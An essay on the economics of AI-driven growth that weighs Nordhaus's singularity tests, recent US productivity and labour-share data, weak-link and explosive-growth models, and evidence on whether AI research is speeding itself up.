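In Nordhaus's model, firms produce output with labour, which grows slowly, and information capital such as computers and software, which improves quickly. Whether growth accelerates depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily firms replace one input with the other. With an elasticity of 1.25, a 1% fall in the price of information capital relative to wages leads firms to use about 1.25% more of it relative to labour, so its share of their spending rises. If the elasticity were below 1, that share would shrink, and better computers would eventually stop adding to growth.

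The growth rate of output is

g(Y) = α·g(effective capital) + (1 − α)·g(labour)

Here α is capital's share of income, and effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its quality. If the elasticity is above 1, α rises towards 1. Eventually, information capital produces more information capital with almost no labour, and growth keeps rising.

Nordhaus simulated this economy with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital whose quality improves by 10% a year. Growth passes 20% a year about when capital's share of income reaches 80%, and becomes enormous after about 70 years. The change takes so long because, at this elasticity, the ratio of capital income to wages rises only with the fifth root of effective capital per worker. For capital's share to rise from 40% to 80%, that ratio must increase sixfold, so effective capital per worker must grow by a factor of 6^5, or nearly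 8,000.

If growth is starting to accelerate, productivity growth should rise, because a growing share of inputs is improving quickly, and capital's share of income should rise with it. Capital, adjusted for quality, should grow faster and faster relative to output. Information capital should make up a growing share of total capital, and its falling price should lower the overall price of capital goods. Wages should also grow ever faster, because total output grows quickly enough to outweigh labour's shrinking share. In the simulation, wage growth reaches 200% a year in year 80.

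### Six tests or seven?

Accounts of the paper differ on how many tests it contains, partly because Nordhaus changed the tests. The results for 2015 come from a summary in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Sign | 2015 version | 2017 version |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth is rising | No | No |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, slowly | Yes, slowly |
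| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | No |
| Information is a growing share of capital | Yes, slowly | Yes, slowly |
| Capital goods are getting much cheaper | No, apart from computers | – |
| Wage growth is rising | No | – |
| The elasticity of substitution is above 1 | – | Unclear |
| Productivity growth is rising outside the information industries | – | No |

Both versions of Nordhaus's article have six tests, and information technology passes two of them. Robin Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* also counts four of six predictions as rejected. After Nordhaus published the article in a journal in 2021, one participant in the forum discussion counted seven tests and five failures, probably by including a separate test of consumer demand.

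The demand test asks whether people spend a growing share of their money on the things that are getting cheaper fastest. If they did, the economy would shift towards its fastest-improving industries, the reverse of Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929 and found a slight shift the other way, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year. Five of the seven tests, including this one, therefore fail.

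The two tests that Nordhaus added in 2017 address weaknesses in the first list. The elasticity determines whether the model can produce a singularity, but the estimates he reviewed were too close to 1 to show whether it can. The test of TFP growth outside the information industries addresses mismeasurement. If statisticians underestimate how fast computers are improving, industries that use computers should appear to get more output from the same inputs, and their TFP growth should rise. Nordhaus found no broad rise up to 2014.

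### The tests in 2026

American productivity growth has recovered since 2019, but only to about its long-run average. The table shows averages for the private nonfarm business sector, taken from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

| Growth, % a year | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
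| Output per hour | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| TFP | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Capital | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Output per unit of capital | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Later figures show little change. Output per hour grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The average since 1947 is also 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output in the same businesses, which produce about three quarters of American GDP, rose by 2.3% over that year. The IMF expects world growth to be slower in 2026 than in 2025.

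Headlines often give one quarter's growth converted to a yearly rate, and these figures are very unstable. In March 2026, the bureau first put productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, but by August it had cut this to 1.6%. That revision is almost as large as the difference in productivity growth between the computer boom of 1995–2004 and the two slow decades before it. The estimate for the first quarter of 2026 went from 0.8% to 0.3%, as Quartz (2026) reported, and then back to 0.8%. *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, an article in the Polish financial newspaper Parkiet, reports that the bureau has also raised its estimates of productivity growth, to 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025.

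Capital's share of income gives the strongest positive result. Labour's share of business output was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, which leaves 47% for capital. (The bureau had reported 52.9% for the previous quarter, but must since have revised that figure up.) Another measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, fell to 49.6%. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which this share is below half.

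Even so, capital's share is far from 80%. Nordhaus projected that it would reach that level in about 2100 if it kept rising by 0.47 percentage points a year. Starting from 47%, it would reach 80% in 2096 at the same rate.

Much of the recent fall in labour's share came from inflation. On the August figures, labour costs per unit of output rose at an annual rate of 1.3% in the second quarter of 2026, while the prices businesses received rose at a rate of 7.0%. This implies that labour's share fell by about 0.7 percentage points in three months. If prices had risen at their 2025 rate of 2.4%, it would have fallen by only about 0.1 points. Pay also failed the test that Nordhaus dropped. In his model, wages grow faster and faster as labour's share falls, but hourly pay after inflation fell by 0.1% over the year to the second quarter and rose by 1.0% over the year to the third.

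The capital figures show no acceleration up to 2025. Capital grew by 2.7% that year, about as fast as in the previous few years and much more slowly than in the 1990s. It grew faster than output until 2019 but at about the same rate afterwards, whereas in the model it would have to pull further ahead of output each year.

The evidence from information capital is mixed. Software and information equipment accounted for about two fifths of the growth in capital in both 2019 and 2024. The contribution from information equipment fell from 0.5 percentage points in 2019 to 0.3 in 2024, while the contribution from research and development, which official statistics also treat as capital, rose. The detailed figures stop in 2024, so they don't include the most recent spending on AI.

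Price data from before the AI boom give little support for an acceleration, because the fall in information technology prices had slowed by the mid-2000s, even with Byrne and colleagues' corrections.

Manufacturing, most of which uses information technology without producing it, also shows no sign of hidden gains. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, total factor productivity fell in 65 of 86 manufacturing industries in 2022 and in 70 in 2023. Factory output was poor in both years, so these figures are weak evidence about the long run, but they don't show the widespread gains that Nordhaus's test requires.

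The tests are better at detecting a large change than an early one. Suppose information capital earns 5% of all income and improves by 10% a year. It adds half a percentage point to growth, which is easy to miss when growth varies by several points from year to year. If its share reached 20%, it would add two points. Nordhaus's estimate of a century or more is less reliable than his finding that the process had not gone far, because the estimate extends today's trends in a straight line even though the process is supposed to accelerate. A participant in the forum discussion also criticized the tests for relying on a small amount of fairly short-term data.

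### Spending on AI or benefiting from it?

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because building a data centre counts as investment. Suppose companies spend an extra $100 billion on data centres and $60 billion of it goes on imported chips and servers. GDP includes the investment minus the imports, so it rises by $40 billion, or about 0.13% in a $30 trillion economy. If spending stays at that level the following year, it keeps GDP higher but adds nothing to growth. Spending would have to rise by another $100 billion each year to give growth the same boost.

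The imports matter less for forecasts of world output. Chips made in Taiwan and installed in Texas don't add to American GDP when companies buy them, but they do add to GWP.

Higher productivity from using AI is what the forecasts of acceleration need. Growth accounting gives a rough way to separate this from investment. On the official figures, growth in capital supplied about 1.0 percentage point of the 2.6% growth in business output in 2025, and labour supplied about 0.7 points. TFP, where most of the gains from using AI better should appear, supplied the remaining 0.8 points, down from 1.5 in 2024. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

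The same method gives a contribution of about 0.4 points in 2024 for all software and information equipment, including everything unrelated to AI. This figure measures what the software and equipment added as inputs to production, not what companies' purchases of them added to GDP that year.

TFP growth gives a generous estimate of the gains from using AI so far. According to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a page in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, TFP grew by 3.9% in 2021, fell by 1.1% in 2022, and then grew by 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. Growth averaged 1.3% a year in 2023–25, compared with 0.6% in 2007–19. If AI caused the whole increase of 0.7 points a year, it raised productivity by about 2% over three years. Its true contribution is probably smaller, because some of this growth was recovery from the fall in 2022, and growth was slowest in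 2025, when businesses had had the most time to learn to use AI.

News reports don't always distinguish the effect of AI spending on productivity from the effect of using AI. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter productivity growth unrevised at 4.9%*, linked fast US productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 to a boom in AI spending. But The Productivity Institute, a British research organisation, put growth over the year to that quarter at only 1.9%. Spending could temporarily raise average output per hour by expanding industries that produce a lot with few workers, even if nobody who used AI became more productive.

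### Could investment be hiding the gains?

A useful technology might not raise measured productivity at first. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why. To benefit from a new technology, firms have to retrain staff, reorganise work and develop new products. Much of this is investment, since it costs money now and pays off later, but statisticians rarely record it as such. They count the hours people spend on it as an input but don't count what those hours create.

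Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. In the second year, five of them stop making units to redesign the firm's work around a new system. Measured output per worker falls by 5%, to 0.95 units, although the five are producing something valuable. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and the new methods let everyone make 1.1 units. Measured productivity rises by 16%, although the new methods improved it by only 10%. On a chart, measured productivity dips below its true level and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

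Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment related to computers and software would raise the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. This argument differs from the one about free internet services because it concerns assets that firms build for themselves.

Hidden investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising as a share of output. If five of a firm's hundred workers redesign its methods every year, measured output is always about 5% too low, but its growth rate is correct. To hide one percentage point of growth a year for five years, firms would have to put an extra 1% of output into unrecorded investment each year, reaching 5% of output in the fifth. That is possible during a major change, but the statistics would be missing a great deal of work, and the investment would have to raise measured output later.

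At first, a J-curve and a useless technology can look the same in national figures, but data on individual firms could distinguish them. If there is a J-curve, firms that adopt AI heavily should fall behind similar firms while they reorganise and overtake them afterwards. Investors may also value those firms at more than their recorded assets, although they could be too optimistic. If AI has no effect, the adopters will pay the costs of adopting it and never pull ahead.

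Supporters of the J-curve also need to say when they expect the productivity gains to appear. The main gains from computers took about thirty years to arrive, and if supporters can always allow that long, no productivity figures in the near future could count as evidence against the theory. The slowdown in TFP growth in 2025 is consistent with a J-curve, but ordinary variation could easily have caused it too.

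### How long until we could tell?

The boom of 1995–2004 is a useful benchmark because it was large, probably came from a new technology, and ended. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points, but how quickly anyone could have recognised that rise depends on how much growth varies from year to year.

Suppose growth in a single year typically differs from its trend by 1.5 percentage points, slightly less than TFP growth varied in 2021–25. The typical error in an average over n years is then 1.5/√n. If we count a rise as real only when it is at least twice that error, we need (3/rise)² years of data, with the rise measured in percentage points.

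| Rise in the growth rate, percentage points | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 (2007–19 to the period since 2019) | 18 |
| 1.3 (the computer boom) | 5 to 6 |
| 3 | 1 |

These are minimum times because they assume that we know the old trend exactly, that each year's growth is independent of the last, and that nobody revises the data. In practice, even a rise of three percentage points would take two or three years to confirm, since the economy can grow that much faster for a year while recovering from a recession.

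By this standard, the faster productivity growth since 2019 isn't yet distinguishable from chance. It has lasted almost seven years, but a rise of 0.7 points would have to last about eighteen to be distinguishable, and the period includes a pandemic. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* reported that growth was strengthening after an unstable start to 2025. That may be right, but a few good quarters aren't enough to establish it.

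A rise that passes the test could still be temporary. An economist watching the computer boom could have been fairly confident by about 2000 that growth had increased, but growth fell back four years later. If AI began a similar boom in 2023, that boom would have to continue beyond 2032 to last longer than the computer boom did.

Super-exponential growth is even harder to establish, because the growth rate has to keep rising. Average growth has to increase by about 1.9 percentage points from one five-year period to the next to stand out from the usual variation. If growth were going to reach 30% within a decade, it would probably increase by much more than that in the first few years, so the data could soon show that forecast to be wrong. But a forecast that productivity growth will rise from 2% to 3% over twenty years could be correct even if the statistics still looked much as they do now.

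## Does steady growth so far count against predictions of acceleration from AI?

Statistics can't yet show whether AI is speeding up growth, so much of the dispute is about how earlier technologies affected it. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet each changed how people work, yet American income per person went on growing at about 2% a year. Those who doubt that growth will accelerate expect AI, like these technologies, to keep growth going as the gains from older inventions run out.

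People have predicted acceleration from new technology before. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration", based on how quickly coal output was doubling. He later expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025). Electricity and the car were just beginning to spread when he wrote, but economic growth in the United States did not undergo a lasting acceleration afterwards.

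However, a handful of precedents can't make acceleration very unlikely. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed estimating the chance of success on the next trial by adding one to the number of past successes and dividing by the number of past trials plus two. If we count four technologies, none of which accompanied a lasting acceleration, the rule gives a 1 in 6 chance that the next one will. Adding the steam engine, which did accompany a lasting rise in growth, raises the chance to 2 in 7, or 29%. The rule is crude, and the answer depends on which inventions we count.

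We also don't know how fast growth would have been without these inventions. If ideas get harder to find, growth would have slowed without the inventions, and each one may have raised it well above what it would otherwise have been.

Charles Jones, who developed semi-endogenous growth theory, accepts part of the argument from precedent. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he writes that AI is in some sense just the latest general purpose technology, one that almost every industry can use, and that it should at least continue the transformation of the past century. But he also calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, though he expects bottlenecks to slow that acceleration.

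### Weak links

Jones calls these bottlenecks weak links. Making almost anything takes many tasks, and speeding up one of them helps only until the others limit output. He points out that a desktop computer now gives each of us 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. In 2017, he and the economists Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones found that AI could in principle drive growth to infinity by producing ideas, but that hard-to-improve industries would still limit it, according to a summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026).

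In a very simple economy, each unit of output takes ten tasks, and each task takes one hour of a worker's time. If machines begin to do one task instantly and for free, a unit takes nine hours, so output per worker rises by 11%. Improving that task further can't raise output per worker. The table shows what happens if machines take over another task every five years.

| Year | Tasks done by machines | Output per worker | Growth over the previous five years, % a year |
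|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 25 | 5 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 35 | 7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| 40 | 8 | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| 45 | 9 | 10.0 | 14.9 |

Growth stays below 4% for 25 years, although machines have taken over half the tasks by then. It then rises quickly because each newly automated task makes up a larger share of the remaining work. Weak links therefore hold growth down most in the early stages of automation. Someone who lived through the first fifteen years of this economy could easily mistake its growth for a steady trend. If people always have to do the tenth task, output can never exceed ten times its starting level.

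In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) applied a more realistic model of this kind to American data. They found that, within a given task, machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Over fifty years, a gap of 3 points a year raises machines' productivity relative to people's more than fourfold. Automation's main benefit is therefore to move work to machines, which improve faster. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a seminar the two economists gave, attributes about half of past growth to automation.

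The paper's projections vary a great deal. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites its projections that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. A gain of 4% by 2040 adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year. But in the paper's fastest scenario, called "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner. Since the same paper includes both a negligible effect and the fastest growth any frontier economy has ever had, weak links alone don't determine the forecast, and the assumed speed of automation matters at least as much.

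Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) presents Jones's essay as a case for small effects in the medium term. The simple economy supports that reading for its first two decades but gives no reason to expect the effects to stay small.

Some weak links could be permanent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still have to check what machines do, and that this checking will prevent a singularity even if it is only 1% of the work. In the simple economy, a remaining 1% would limit output to a hundred times its starting level. If automating the other 99% took 17 years, growth would average 31% a year over that time. A permanent weak link therefore rules out endless acceleration but still allows a long period of explosive growth.

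### Could AI restore the old feedback?

Davidson argued in 2021 that no earlier technology removed the constraint that held growth steady, which was that higher output stopped leading to more people after the demographic transition. Engines and computers let each worker do more, but firms couldn't use their profits to build more workers.

AI that could do everything workers do would change this. Firms could spend part of their output on more AI systems, which would produce more output and ideas, and firms could then buy still more AI systems. Growth accelerated when more output led to more people, who had more ideas, so Davidson thought we should expect it to accelerate again when more output leads to more AI systems.

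Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI put this into numbers in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Let output be

Y = A·K^m

where A is technology, K is the stock of machines, and m is how strongly output responds to having more of them. If research effort grows by 1%, technology eventually grows by about 0.32%, on estimates from Bloom and colleagues, because ideas get harder to find. So if machines and research effort both grow by 1%, output grows by (0.32 + m)%. When this is more than 1%, output grows faster than the stock of machines, which leaves more to invest per machine, and growth speeds up. When it is less than 1%, growth slows down.

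Growth accelerates only if the total is above 1, which requires m to be above 0.68. Capital now earns between a third and a half of income, so m is at most about 0.5 and the total is at most about 0.82. Investment alone therefore can't make growth accelerate. If machines could do all the work, doubling them could double output, so m would be 1, the total would be 1.32, and growth would accelerate. This calculation already includes the diminishing returns to research that are often raised as an objection to Davidson's argument.

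The same theory explains why earlier inventions did not change the growth rate, since none of them let firms manufacture workers. As Erdil and Besiroglu point out, if lasting growth depends on the number of people, its highest rate should be close to the highest rate of population growth, or about 3% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu also have an argument that doesn't require any new ideas. They calculate that investment alone could push growth above 30% if an AI system that replaces one worker costs no more than

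$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves. They estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, and that hardware with this capacity costs about $15,000. The economy would then need to save 20% of its output, which Western countries have done in the past. At $50,000 per worker, it would need to save 46%. The low cost assumes that AI software becomes as efficient as the brain, and it covers only computing and electricity, so physical work would also require robots.

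Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate how fast such an economy could grow. They expect growth to rise towards 20% to 30% a year, the rate at which computing power has historically accumulated, once machines can do every essential task. But they assume that energy and other equipment keep up with computing, and these are among the inputs most likely to fall behind. The estimate therefore describes what could happen if nothing else runs short.

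Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. He also thought stagnation was highly plausible. Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warn against relying on the figure.

Davidson's more recent work requires much less automation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops: advances in each field of research help the others, and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. This is the main difference from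 Jones and Tonetti's model, in which weak links hold growth back because the remaining human work improves so slowly. The six-year figure follows from the model's assumptions and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

### Other objections

Growth of 30% a year would be unprecedented. Davidson replies that the growth rate has risen tenfold before. In Roodman's figures, annual growth in gross world product first passed 0.03% in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The 5000 BCE date is unreliable, but the rise from 0.3% to 3% is well established. Davidson thinks 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another tenfold rise.

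In 2021 Davidson also considered the objection that no part of the economy was growing explosively. The world's AI computing capacity now is, growing 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). This weakens the objection only a little, because computing grew very quickly for decades without making the whole economy accelerate.

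Land and energy may be a more serious limit, because investment can't create land and takes time to increase the energy supply. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, such resources reduce m. If they account for a tenth of output, m is 0.9 and the total is 1.22, so growth still accelerates. If they account for a third, the total is 0.99 and growth slowly declines. Erdil and Besiroglu rightly complain that people who raise this objection rarely calculate how much growth the limits would allow, but cost disease could raise the share of land and energy as other things become cheaper.

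Governments could also restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think that preventing explosive growth this way would generally take lasting worldwide coordination, because the incentives to build AI are strong and training it keeps getting cheaper. Less organised opposition can still cause delays. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Companies can build elsewhere, so the cancellations are better evidence that opposition can slow growth than that it can prevent it.

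Some customers may prefer human workers to AI. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people who raise this objection don't take seriously the idea of AI that can flexibly replace workers. Their reply works for accountants but not for live musicians, whose audiences may want a human performer however good the machines are. No technical advance removes a weak link of this kind. How much it matters depends on the share of their income people would spend on such human work once everything else was cheap.

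Research has weak links too. Benjamin Jones argued in 2025 that if AI can help with only some parts of research, adding computing power without adding human researchers brings smaller and smaller gains. Cunningham and colleagues list other possible shortages, including computing power for experiments and good training data. Davidson and colleagues again reply that automation may advance fast enough to overcome these limits, but nobody yet knows whether it will.

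### How quickly can each round of improvement happen?

In the feedback argument, AI systems or machines help make better ones, which then do the same. Ord calls the length of each such round the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date. Each round adds a finite amount, so reaching infinity requires infinitely many rounds before that date. This is possible only if the rounds get shorter fast enough for their total length to be finite.

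The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. In it, AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years.

If no round can take less than three months, speed doubles four times in the first three years and nine months, then once every three months. From then on it grows 16-fold a year, but it never becomes infinite. Ord considers a similar path plausible for AI. Progress would accelerate while the rounds got shorter, continue at a fast exponential rate once they stopped getting shorter, and level off as the possible improvements ran out.

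The minimum length of a round of improvement varies greatly. Ord estimates that improving the software tools around an AI model can take seconds, and improving the way companies train models can take months. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on computer chips, could take decades. The fastest rounds affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower parts improve too.

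Ord's argument applies even more strongly to physical production. Factories, mines and power stations take months or years to build, and that time will not shrink to zero, so GDP cannot become infinite at a finite date.

The argument from steady growth is much weaker against predictions of explosive growth. At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years. If robots and factories could build a complete copy of themselves every two years, the economy would grow by 41% a year, even if the process never got any faster. If each round of production added only 10% to the stock of equipment, a round would have to take less than about four and a half months for growth to reach 30% a year.

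These times are still very short by current standards. American business capital grew by 2.7% in 2025, and at that rate it would take 26 years to double. Explosive growth would require it to double about ten times as fast. Better software could help design and run the factories, but people or machines would still have to build them.

### Is AI research speeding itself up yet?

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, as "a question of parameters". Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, tried to estimate those parameters. They looked for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more researchers or computing power.

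Their test multiplies three numbers. One is how much algorithms improve for each increase in research effort. Both have been growing about threefold a year, so this number is 1. Another is how much better algorithms raise AI capabilities. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points each time algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The last number, x, is how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if

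1 × 6.5 × x > 1

so x has to be above about 0.15. In other words, each extra point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by comparing two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would require AI to make them more than nine times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

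That conclusion depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year, but they cite estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold. The next table changes only this rate and keeps their other figures.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold (their assumption) | 15% |
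| 10-fold | 7% |

A gain of 9% a point would already be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration under the highest estimate. The estimates cover different stages of AI development and the 9% is probably too high, so this doesn't mean that such an acceleration has begun. But the public data are too poor to put much weight on the gap between 9% and 15%.

GDP growth might not accelerate even if AI research began to accelerate on its own. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. They expect the fastest progress in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could become extremely good at these while improving slowly at less clearly defined work. Growth in the wider economy would then look much as it did during earlier advances in computing.

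### What do forecasters expect?

Many economists forecast that steady growth will continue. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find in 2021, experts on average expected world income per person to grow by 2.1% a year until 2100. All of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. But the survey gave them growth rates only for 1900–2000 and didn't mention advanced AI. Their answers therefore show what economists infer from steady growth when they aren't asked whether AI might end it.

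Business leaders also expect little change soon. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years, or less than 0.3% a year. Executives probably know their own plans better than they know how AI will develop, so the survey is better evidence about the next few years than about the 2030s.

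| Forecast | Output | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, reported by Davidson | 2.1% growth a year per person to 2100 | The twentieth century is a good guide |
| Executives, reported by Cunningham and colleagues | 0.8% higher after three years because of AI | Firms carry out their current plans |
| Jones and Tonetti, reported by Coey | 4% higher by 2040 | Weak links remain important |
| Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, reported by Bayesian Investor | 13% growth a year by 2040 | Moore's law applies everywhere |
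| Growiec and Prettner | Growth rising towards 20–30% a year | Machines can do all essential work |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% growth a year by 2040 | Automation comes sooner than Jones expects |

These forecasts differ mainly in how much work machines will take over and how soon. Opinion is also divided on how fast AI itself will advance. In August 2025, forecasters put the chance at 8% to 20% that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance at 60% that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

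### Is AI one more technology?

Both sides would expect steady growth so far. If new technologies only ever sustain growth, it should have stayed near 2% through the age of electricity and computers. If scarce labour kept growth near 2%, it should also have stayed there, because none of those technologies made people unnecessary. We therefore can't tell from the record which explanation is right. But the record does count against forecasts of acceleration that rest only on a larger economy or more researchers.

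The answer depends on whether AI will leave a large amount of valuable work that only people can do. Jones and Tonetti treat AI as the latest step in a long history of automation, in which farming moved from hoes to horse-drawn ploughs, tractors and satellite-guided tractors. At each step, farming needed fewer people, and those displaced found other work that machines couldn't do. Growiec and Prettner think this pattern ends once AI is better than people at tasks of every level of difficulty, because there would then be no such work for displaced workers to move into.

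Fisher and Severini argue that such disagreements are mostly philosophical, depending more on how people interpret the history of technology than on the technology itself. That is true of much of the debate, but some of it can be tested. If AI is like earlier automation, firms that use it heavily should keep finding new tasks for people, and labour should remain their main bottleneck. If it is different, those firms should be able to expand by buying more computing power and machines while hiring few or no people.

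Predictions of acceleration also depend on whether labour was the constraint that kept growth steady, as Davidson thought likely. If something else limits how fast technology improves, millions of AI researchers might not speed it up much. Explosive growth would then have to come from sheer numbers of AI workers and robots, and depend on how cheaply and quickly factories could make them.
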